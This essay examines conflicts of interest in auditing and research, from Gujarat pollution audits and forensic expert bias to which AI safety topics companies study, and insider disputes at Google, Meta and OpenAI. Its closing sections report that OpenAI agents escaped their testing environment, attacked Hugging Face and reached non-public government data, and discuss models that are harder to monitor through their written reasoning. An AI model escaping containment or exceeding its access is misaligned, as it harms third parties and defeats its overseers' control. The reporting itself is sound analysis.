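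The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst ones. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board's pattern of punishment, which gave plants slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest audit. When a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off its utilities in under 10% of cases. At more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

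The treatment combined several changes, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The fourth, pay for accuracy, may have had an effect, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, just when that pay began. But all the plants under the new system got that change at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. If a central pool pays auditors but plants still choose them, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If fees rise but nobody checks the audits, auditors might keep the extra money without auditing any better. The Gujarat results therefore support the whole package, which makes them hard to cite in support of a single reform, such as paying AI assessors from an industry fund.

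Some weaker evidence comes from inside a single credit rating agency. Griffin and Tang (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two of the agency's teams that judged the same complex bundles of debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. This wasn't an experiment, and the teams may have differed in other ways, but it is close to the comparison that matters for a separate safety body.

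### Bias that the assessor doesn't notice

The Gujarat auditors probably knew they were making numbers up. An honest assessor may also come to favour the side that pays, but this is harder to study. In real trials, lawyers pick experts they expect to agree with them, so disagreement between the two sides' experts may only reflect how the lawyers chose them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes how the psychologist Daniel Murrie avoided this problem with an elaborate deception.

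Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. Only four participants saw through the deception, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013).

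The side mattered more on the PCL-R than on the other scale, the Static-99R. The PCL-R is a psychopathy checklist on which the expert must decide, for example, whether someone is glib or superficially charming. The Static-99R relies mostly on facts such as age and previous convictions, and the difference on that scale reached statistical significance in only one of the four cases.

Experts can show bias in how they present even an objective score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 experts who assess sexual offenders. Those who worked for the prosecution were more likely to compare an offender with a high-risk group, which makes the same score sound worse. Unlike Murrie's experiment, the survey didn't assign experts to a side, so it can't separate the effect of the employer from the opinions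 they already held.

Murrie told Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that when he asked participants in the experiment who was most vulnerable to this bias, they generally named someone unlike themselves. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. An AI assessor who sincerely says that a company's money has no influence on their judgement may also be mistaken. It's unclear how much the bias changes real verdicts, since courts hear other evidence too.

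Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether paying people to be accurate would remove this kind of bias. Participants judged the value of a company while affiliated with one side of a deal. Their judgments leaned towards that side, even when they were private and participants had a clear incentive to be objective. The researchers infer that participants believed their own biased estimates.

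This appears to contradict the Gujarat experiment, where pay for accuracy seems to have helped. I think the difference in task is the most likely explanation.

An auditor who invents a reading knows the true one or could measure it, so paying for accuracy and threatening to check the work can lead the auditor to report it. Someone who has honestly misjudged a company's value has no more accurate figure to report. For AI models, paying for accuracy and repeating measurements should therefore work better on a question like "how often did the model complete the attack?" than on "are the safeguards good enough?"

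### Telling people about the conflict

An easier remedy is to disclose the conflict of interest without removing it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked participants to estimate the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had studied the jar more closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

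Advisers with a reason to exaggerate did so, and they exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict of interest. The estimators allowed for this, but not by enough, and made worse estimates than when nobody had told them. One explanation is that a bit of exaggeration seems fair to advisers once the listener has been warned. The same researchers again found harmful effects of disclosure in experiments in 2011.

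In Sah and Loewenstein's later paper *Nothing to Declare* (2014), however, advisers could turn down the conflict of interest, and more of them did so when they expected to have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore do some good when an assessor can refuse a fee or sell some shares. It does much less for an employee whose whole salary comes from the company, because the employee can only remove the conflict by leaving the job.

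### From smokestacks to AI models

Parts of the Gujarat system would be fairly easy to copy. A second group could rerun a random fifth of an assessor's tests on the same version of a model and compare the scores. Randomly assigning assessors to companies would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and each needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should perhaps last longer than a year where an auditor has to put effort into getting to know a client.

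Honest reports also do little good if a company can ignore them. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were mainly those the state pollution board was likely to punish.

The largest gap in this evidence concerns how assessors choose their questions. In Gujarat, regulations fixed which pollutants auditors had to measure, so an auditor could falsify a reading but couldn't quietly drop a pollutant. The experiment didn't reward auditors for finding pollutants missing from the list, and paying them for accuracy might even have discouraged them from looking, since time spent on an unlisted chemical earned nothing. The forensic experts had even less choice, because the researchers gave them both the files and the scales. These experiments therefore support changing who pays and appoints an assessor when the worry is a false or slanted answer, but they don't show that this change would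 lead anyone to ask better questions.

Researchers could test this directly on AI evaluators. The simplest version would follow Murrie's design, giving experienced evaluators the same records of a model's behaviour and telling half of them that the developer is paying and the other half that a regulator is. To study the choice of questions, researchers could give each evaluator a fixed budget and a list of 20 possible studies, a few of which might cost the developer a lot of revenue. If evaluators who believed they worked for the developer picked those studies less often, that would be direct evidence that an employer's interests influence which questions people ask.

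## What company researchers study and publish, by count

Nobody has run that experiment, but researchers have looked for a similar effect in published work. They sort papers by topic and by the author's employer or funder, then compare what companies and universities study. If companies publish much less on topics that could hurt their sales, they may be avoiding those topics, though a gap can have other causes.

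Counts of company research depend on how researchers assign papers to companies and topics. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers about 2,300 safety papers, of which Google DeepMind has 42 if its staff must have led the work and 107 if one author from the company is enough. Google DeepMind comes just behind MATS, a research fellowship programme, and Mila, an institute in Montreal, under the stricter rule, and has more than twice as many papers as Anthropic under the looser one. Sorting by topic is also hard because a paper on chatbots that flatter their users could count as alignment, ethics or user welfare, and a search for "addictive" will miss papers that use the word "overuse" instead.

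### Drugs and diets

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. Reports of clinical trials usually state who funded them, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared more than 8,000 trials.

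Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored studies would. Lundh and colleagues rate the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. Only four papers compared findings about harms, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

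The company-sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is a bias the standard checks can't explain. Part of it may come from the choice of question. A company can compare its new drug with a placebo instead of the best existing treatment, and a well-run trial of that kind would pass the checks. But companies may also pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising, which would produce more favorable results without any bias.

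The pattern is similar in more recent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and in 80% of those that also had other funders.

These figures are about answers, but Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on how industry affects the choice of questions. *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (University of Sydney, 2018) summarises the review. In 19 of the articles, researchers found that industry tends to prioritise questions about things it can sell. Food companies, for example, typically fund research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, and less on whole diets. Another seven articles drew on internal industry documents, which are much better evidence of motive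 than any count. The documents show that the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries planned research agendas to support their policy positions and protect themselves from lawsuits.

The review doesn't give one overall effect size, but an earlier paper by some of the same researchers has figures for obesity. *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues, 2017) sorted 213 randomised trials by topic and reported that 33.1% of industry-funded trials addressed dietary behaviour, compared with 66.9% of the rest. These percentages add up to exactly 100, so they may instead show how the dietary behaviour trials divide between the two kinds of funder. If so, they don't show what share of each group's trials addressed the topic. The paper also found that trials rarely considered how processed the food was, whoever funded them, so a question can go largely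 unstudied even without industry funding.

An industry can also influence a research agenda by funding good research on something else. More than 40% of the Coca-Cola and Mars research that the Sydney group analysed was about physical activity. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) gives the older example of tobacco companies promoting research on asbestos and lung cancer. That research was worth doing, since asbestos does cause lung cancer, but it also drew attention away from cigarettes.

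### Companies and universities compared

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed comparison for AI. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or one of six American universities. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. The dataset also includes work from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, but not system cards.

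The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "alignment" to find safety papers, then had an OpenAI model check the matches. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the model sorted into eight categories. The researchers divided credit for each paper among its authors, so a company with two of four authors got credit for half a paper.

By this measure, 16% of company papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of university papers. Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and published little on policy or on what happens after a model's release. University research on ethics and bias had much more influence than company research on the same topics.

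Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for mentions of eight areas where they think deployed models carry high risks. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned at least one. They call this severe neglect by companies, though universities did only slightly better by the same measure. The table compares the number of papers companies published in each area with the number they would have published at the universities' rate.

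| Area | University papers | Company papers | Company papers at the universities' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 12 |
| Influence on users and related behaviour | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Nearly all of the shortfall is in medicine, misinformation and finance, where companies published 26 papers but would have published about 61 at the universities' rate. On accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, they published twice as many papers as that rate would imply. That fits the theory, because paying customers notice these faults.

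The row on influence matters most to the argument that companies avoid some topics. It covers flattery, persuasion, addictive features and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it. Some of these make a product more engaging, so a company might prefer not to study them, yet companies published about as many papers in this row as they would have at the universities' rate. The numbers are so small that one large project could change this result. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction or on users forming relationships with a model. Their search terms included "addictive" but not "dependence" or "overreliance", so they may have missed some.

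Universities may also be a poor benchmark. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. If academics avoid the same topics as their funders, comparing companies with universities will understate how much companies avoid.

### Earlier and later counts

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked only at technical work on making models safe at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 39% were on better ways to train models with human feedback, 24% on interpreting what happens inside a model, 13% on robustness and 11% on testing for dangerous capabilities. They corrected an earlier count after a fault in their code left out relevant papers.

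Training with human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so companies have a commercial reason to work on it. Delaney and colleagues considered commercial, reputational and regulatory incentives for every topic. They identified three topics with few or no papers that companies were unlikely to gain much more reason to study. These were multi-agent safety, which covers the risks that arise when AI systems interact (no papers); building deliberately misaligned models to study them (one paper); and designing systems that are safe from the start (two papers).

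The count also included no papers on controlling a model that its developer doesn't trust, but that may only be because the approach was new at the time, even outside companies.

More recent counts of the whole field show that it, too, neglects some of the questions companies might avoid. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) counts papers at the main AI conferences on how generative AI affects people's thinking and mental health. It found ten among about 18,000 papers in 2025, compared with more than 2,000 on AI safety in general. It found only two papers on addiction and none on deskilling, in which people lose abilities by leaving the work to a machine. Seven leading developers also gave these harms little attention in the technical documents they published with their models between 2022 and 2025.

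*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only 11% of them mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The definitions explain part of this difference, because each paper could have only one label and "ethics" meant research on harms to people and groups. A study of how chatbots affect lonely users would probably have counted as ethics. Silva's finding that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements is less ambiguous. Such measurements can show what a model does but not how its users are doing a year later.

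Neither of these shows how company authors differ from academics. A smaller count from January 2026, *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, compares companies by the share of their publications that concern safety. It shows a clear downward trend at Anthropic. The author suggests that this may be because staff who build products such as Claude Code have begun to publish more. The amount of safety research could have stayed the same or grown while its share fell.

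### When outsiders chose the questions

A count can't show what researchers would have studied if someone else had set the agenda, but a pilot that Anthropic ran in spring 2026 gives some idea. Anthropic (2026) says that three outside groups wrote their own research questions and used the company's data to answer them. It believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

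Each group used Anthropic Insights, the tool the company's own researchers use, to analyse roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of advice the user wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation. The tool then groups the answers into categories. The outside researchers saw the categories and the percentage of conversations in each, but never the conversations themselves.

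The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford studied how people divide work with Claude. It found that in more than half of conversations, people handed Claude a consequential task, meaning one that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. They handed them over most often when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. Users set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and generally adapted what Claude wrote instead of copying it. How much they understood and learned from it varied.

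Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab is studying how people feel while they use Claude. In its early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. A friendly user may also get a friendlier reply, so the results don't show which came first. The lab also found that patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment closely resembled those of people browsing the web.

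METR studied how much time coding agents save. It compared how long tasks took with different Claude models to Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Its preliminary finding is that newer models save more time. To check the method, METR compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation. Oxford and METR had not finished their write-ups when Anthropic described the pilot.

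Anthropic kept the right to review the work for users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups could otherwise publish what they liked, and the agreements state that this includes findings inconvenient for the company. Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study, mainly because those categories described how users had got round its safeguards, and it told the researchers why.

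The company also had less obvious control over the outside studies, because it chose the three groups and built the tool. Its own staff can spend weeks rewording a question until the categories make sense, but the groups would have needed a new privacy review for each attempt, which would have made their studies impractical. They therefore practised on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that leans towards casual and creative use, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations.

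METR's proposal resembled a study by Anthropic's economists, and Anthropic put the two teams in touch. But Anthropic writes that its partners also did research "we would not have thought to design ourselves". That supports the weak form of the argument for a separate safety body, that important questions go unasked without one. It doesn't suggest that Anthropic avoided those questions, because by its own account nobody at the company had thought of the studies.

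The pilot was a mild test of whether a company will let outsiders ask something it would rather not know. A finding that newer models save more time helps to sell them. Stanford's result is more awkward for the company because it raises the question of how often Claude's legal and financial guidance is wrong, which nobody in the pilot set out to measure. The Oxford study came closest to examining whether Claude makes its users dependent, but percentages from two months of conversations can't show whether it does.

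### What a gap in publications can mean

Companies may leave a topic to universities because universities are better placed to study it. This could explain much of the shortfall in medicine, since academics often work with hospitals and can recruit patients. It doesn't explain the shortfall on dependence, where the companies hold the usage logs and ought to be ahead. Companies publish on flattery and persuasion at about the same rate as universities, but this is less reassuring than it first appears, because the logs should put them ahead there too.

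Companies may also have done the research without publishing it, which Delaney and colleagues call a potentially significant limitation of their count. A company may not publish safety work because doing so would help competitors or attackers, or because nobody wants to spend time writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues noticed that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, perhaps for competitive reasons. They also left out system cards, so they missed some of the testing that companies do make public.

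Some topics are harder to study than others. An abusive reply is visible in the text, while a loss of critical thinking develops over many conversations and may not show in any one of them. Chalkidis and Søgaard list this difficulty as one of five possible reasons for the gap they found, along with regulation, commercial incentives, the appeal of easy progress, and industry's influence over academic research. They say the list rests largely on their own perception, and nobody has measured how much each reason contributes.

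Separating these explanations requires records from inside a company. Suppose staff at one company could have proposed 60 studies, 30 of which might have cost it revenue, and that it published three papers on those risky topics and 12 on the rest. Any of the following could have happened:

- Staff proposed all 60, and managers approved five of the risky studies and 20 of the others. The company then published 60% of each kind.
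- Managers approved 20 of each kind, and the company held back most of the risky results.
- Staff proposed only five risky studies and 20 others, and managers approved them all. The company again published 60% of each kind.

An outsider counting papers would see three and 12 each time. A list of the studies the company had started would reveal the suppressed results, but the outsider would also need the rejected proposals to tell whether managers or staff had narrowed the agenda. Those records would need to include each study's cost and method, because managers might have rejected the risky studies for being expensive or badly designed. Even a complete set of proposals wouldn't show why staff had proposed so few risky studies. They might have expected a refusal or been more interested in something else.

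Researchers could learn a little about this without a company's help. Strauss and colleagues note that AI experts constantly move between universities and companies, so researchers could compare what the same people published before and after moving. If they wrote less about harms to users after joining a company, and more again after leaving, their employer would be a likely reason. But people may change jobs because they want to change topics, and those who care most about such harms may never join a company.

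Anthropic hopes to expand the pilot and has invited researchers to say what they would study with its data. If it does expand the pilot, it could provide better evidence by publishing every proposal it receives and its reasons for refusing any. Outsiders could then check whether it was less willing to accept proposals that threatened its revenue.

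## Reports from inside AI companies of questions avoided or blocked

AI companies don't generally publish the research proposals they turn down. Outsiders learn about avoided questions mostly from former employees, from documents that leaked or came out in court, and from journalists who followed up on these. Unlike a count of papers, these accounts can include the reason for a decision, but the person giving it is usually on one side of a dispute.

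### Google in 2020

In 2020 Google introduced a "sensitive topics" review. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they began work on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or politics. Reuters reported in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) that managers had asked researchers on at least three papers not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. The article drew on an internal page about the policy, internal messages and interviews.

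A draft of one of those papers, about systems that recommend content, warned that they could spread disinformation, produce unfair results and lead to political polarisation. The published version said they could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The answer was clearly softened, since the draft and the final text both exist. The rule about consulting before starting could also have stopped some studies altogether.

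That December, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left after the company asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names from it. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work, and that Google supported research on AI ethics and was improving its review process. The paper came out in March 2021. By then Google had dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. People outside Google could read the paper but could not see the evidence about either woman's conduct.

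### OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Less than a year later, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across the company. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, replied that safety work had to keep improving and that they were willing to delay releases if a model wasn't ready. Their reply, as Axios reports it, gave no figure for the computing power the team had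 received.

If Leike is right, some studies were not run even though nobody forbade them. OpenAI's promise is public, but the records of how much computing power the team requested and received are not. Those records would show whether OpenAI broke its promise or the team wanted more than its share. An outsider would also need the team's list of postponed experiments to know which questions were affected.

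Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concern about safety who left OpenAI around that time. OpenAI reportedly dismissed two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov of the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Another of the eight, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company later.

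Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, resigned in October 2024, and the company disbanded his team too. His account is milder, in that he seems to have found the company's limits on publication too tight but did not accuse it of burying anything. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that he expected more freedom to publish and more independence at a nonprofit, and that he said OpenAI had offered to support his work there.

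### Google DeepMind's stricter vetting in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times published *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race*, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers. They described a tougher approval process for papers and a six-month embargo on "strategic" work about generative AI. One current employee said that Google DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that Google's Gemini was less capable or less safe than rival models, particularly OpenAI's GPT-4.

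If that account is accurate, the company suppressed an answer that a researcher had already found. The same employee also said that the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor, which suggests that the company was not only trying to hide bad news about itself. Google DeepMind said that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish, and a person close to the company told the newspaper that the company routinely publishes work on security flaws after giving the developer time to respond.

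Strauss and colleagues noticed that Google DeepMind published less in 2024 than in 2023, which fits the researchers' description. The drop doesn't show whether the vetting was stricter for safety findings than for methods that competitors could copy. The papers and the reviewers' comments would settle that, but they aren't public.

### Meta's research on harm to its users

Meta develops AI models, but the best-documented claims about its research concern its social networks and virtual reality headsets. In September 2025, current and former employees gave Congress documents about research on children in virtual reality, and two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. They alleged that the company's lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed safety research. A 2021 presentation in the documents advised researchers that they could reduce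 the risk of sensitive studies by involving lawyers, so that legal privilege would protect the results from disclosure in court.

Sattizahn also described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults in virtual reality had propositioned his brother, who was under ten. According to Sattizahn, his manager ordered the recording and notes deleted. Meta replied that the employees had combined a few examples into a false story. It said that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, and that privacy law requires companies to delete data from children under 13 if a parent hasn't consented. Meta didn't say how many studies it had refused, which makes the number of approvals harder to interpret. The privacy rule could explain why Meta deleted a recording, but Meta could have preserved the warning by keeping an anonymous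 summary of what the teenager said.

Two months later, court filings by American school districts and others suing Meta described a 2020 company study called Project Mercury. Working with the survey company Nielsen, Meta asked people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a week. Those who did reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. The filings allege that Meta then ended the work and internally dismissed the results as a product of negative media coverage. Reuters, in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), quotes one employee who compared silence about the findings to tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

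That objection has some merit. People know when they have given up Facebook, so the experiment can't be blinded, and someone who has read that social media is harmful may expect to feel better without it. But this would be a reason to improve the design, for instance by measuring participants' expectations beforehand. The plaintiffs chose which internal messages to quote, so the filings may leave out a serious discussion of the method.

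Project Mercury comes closest to the hypothetical study of whether an AI assistant makes its users dependent. It had a similar design and the same potential conflict with revenue. A team at Meta did ask the question and got an answer, but according to the filings the company withheld it and ran no further study. Besides independence in choosing the first study, the team would have needed the right to publish and enough money to continue.

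### OpenAI's economists in 2025

Four people familiar with the matter told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible economic damage, and that this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures from the economics team (*OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, December 2025). One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company.

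Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. OpenAI said it had hired its first chief economist and broadened its economic research. Kwon has a point, because a company that documents a harm and does nothing is also open to criticism. But his position could discourage studies of harms that OpenAI can't fix. If AI leads employers to cut junior jobs, OpenAI has no obvious product to solve this, but governments and school leavers would still benefit from early warning.

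The public evidence consists of internal messages and the impressions of people close to the team. It doesn't include the title of any withheld study, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI suppressed results, softened them or steered the economists towards other questions.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had all recently voiced alarm in public. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, collects some of their posts. Balesni put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 10%. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so.

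They had also worked closely with outsiders. When METR investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, Korbak was its main technical contact at the company, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Balesni was also trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced systems so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for such a slowdown, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

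The technical question behind the dispute was whether people will still be able to follow how the newest models reach their answers. Since late 2024 many models have written out their reasoning before answering, and researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new models used designs that are harder to monitor in this way. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* notes that the design feature at issue in GPT-6 Astra was "opaque recurrence". OpenAI considers its models' designs among its most valuable secrets, and it began looking for a leak.

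Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says that security staff then asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their messages with an outside safety researcher, on the encrypted app Signal, to disappear. A week later, it says, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Disappearing messages are consistent with both passing on secrets and taking ordinary care over privacy. They also make it harder for either side to prove what the conversations contained.

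Each of the three has described the reason OpenAI gave. The accounts below come from their posts and letter, as reported by KJZZ and Financial Express.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which messages were wrong |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details from what he sent and kept his managers informed |
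| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked, and she told the executive as soon as she opened a sensitive message by mistake |

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being the source of the article in The Information. They also said they had talked to board members and senior executives about their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers keep talking openly with outside experts. They also wanted written rules on how staff may work with such experts, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

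OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full. The company said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. It also said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that it never dismisses anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Later in October it spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", as The Hans India reports, but gave no details. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

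The researchers believe the stated reasons were a pretext. Korbak thinks OpenAI dismissed him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had punished them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests" of the company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He was less certain after the Wall Street Journal's report, and said part of him hoped the cause was only a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep.

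Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter, and some facts fit both accounts. The letter says that OpenAI was writing its internal rules for the Hugging Face investigation while that investigation was under way. This may mean that the three broke no rule that existed at the time, or that they went further than their managers had intended. They may also have broken a rule and been treated more harshly than quieter employees would have been. To judge that, an outsider would need the rules in force over the summer, the investigators' report, and a record of how OpenAI handled similar breaches by staff who hadn't criticised it.

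In Grossman's model of the apple seller, silence counts against the seller because the seller could easily disclose. OpenAI's silence is harder to interpret, because an employer has legal and ethical reasons not to publish details of a former employee's misconduct, but would also keep quiet if it had little to publish. thezvi, a strong critic of the company, concedes that such legal and ethical reasons exist. He also points to OpenAI's record, including the Aschenbrenner case.

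Nobody has identified a study by the three that OpenAI suppressed. METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack in August, and OpenAI's statement lists several of the company's publications on monitoring. If the dismissals cause one of the four failures, it will probably be the first, because researchers who are unsure what they may say to outsiders will ask fewer awkward questions. Wang predicts that staff will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". She may be right, but she is in a dispute with the company. Current employees' silence is weak evidence for her prediction, since people who feel safe also tend not to comment on colleagues' dismissals.

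The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. So far it hasn't. In October it disclosed that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked inside the company, and in November it announced a wider assessor programme. These steps are better evidence than its statement that it agreed with the letter, which required no action. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that on 31 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its newest models in place until independent oversight exists.

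### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which its agents got out of control. Several states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's suit, filed in June, accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). California's case is more useful here because it concerns how OpenAI tests its models and what it tells people about the results.

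The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. It also says the company "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped their testing environment.

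Missing a warning and ignoring one are different failures. If OpenAI staff ignored the signs, they had a finding and didn't act on it. If they missed them, either nobody was asking whether the agents were still contained or the monitoring was too poor for anyone to tell. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, which suggests that staff missed the signs. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the complaint also cites an incident in June, when agents reached non-public data on Australian government websites. Whether OpenAI missed or ignored that warning depends on when somebody there first knew about the incident.

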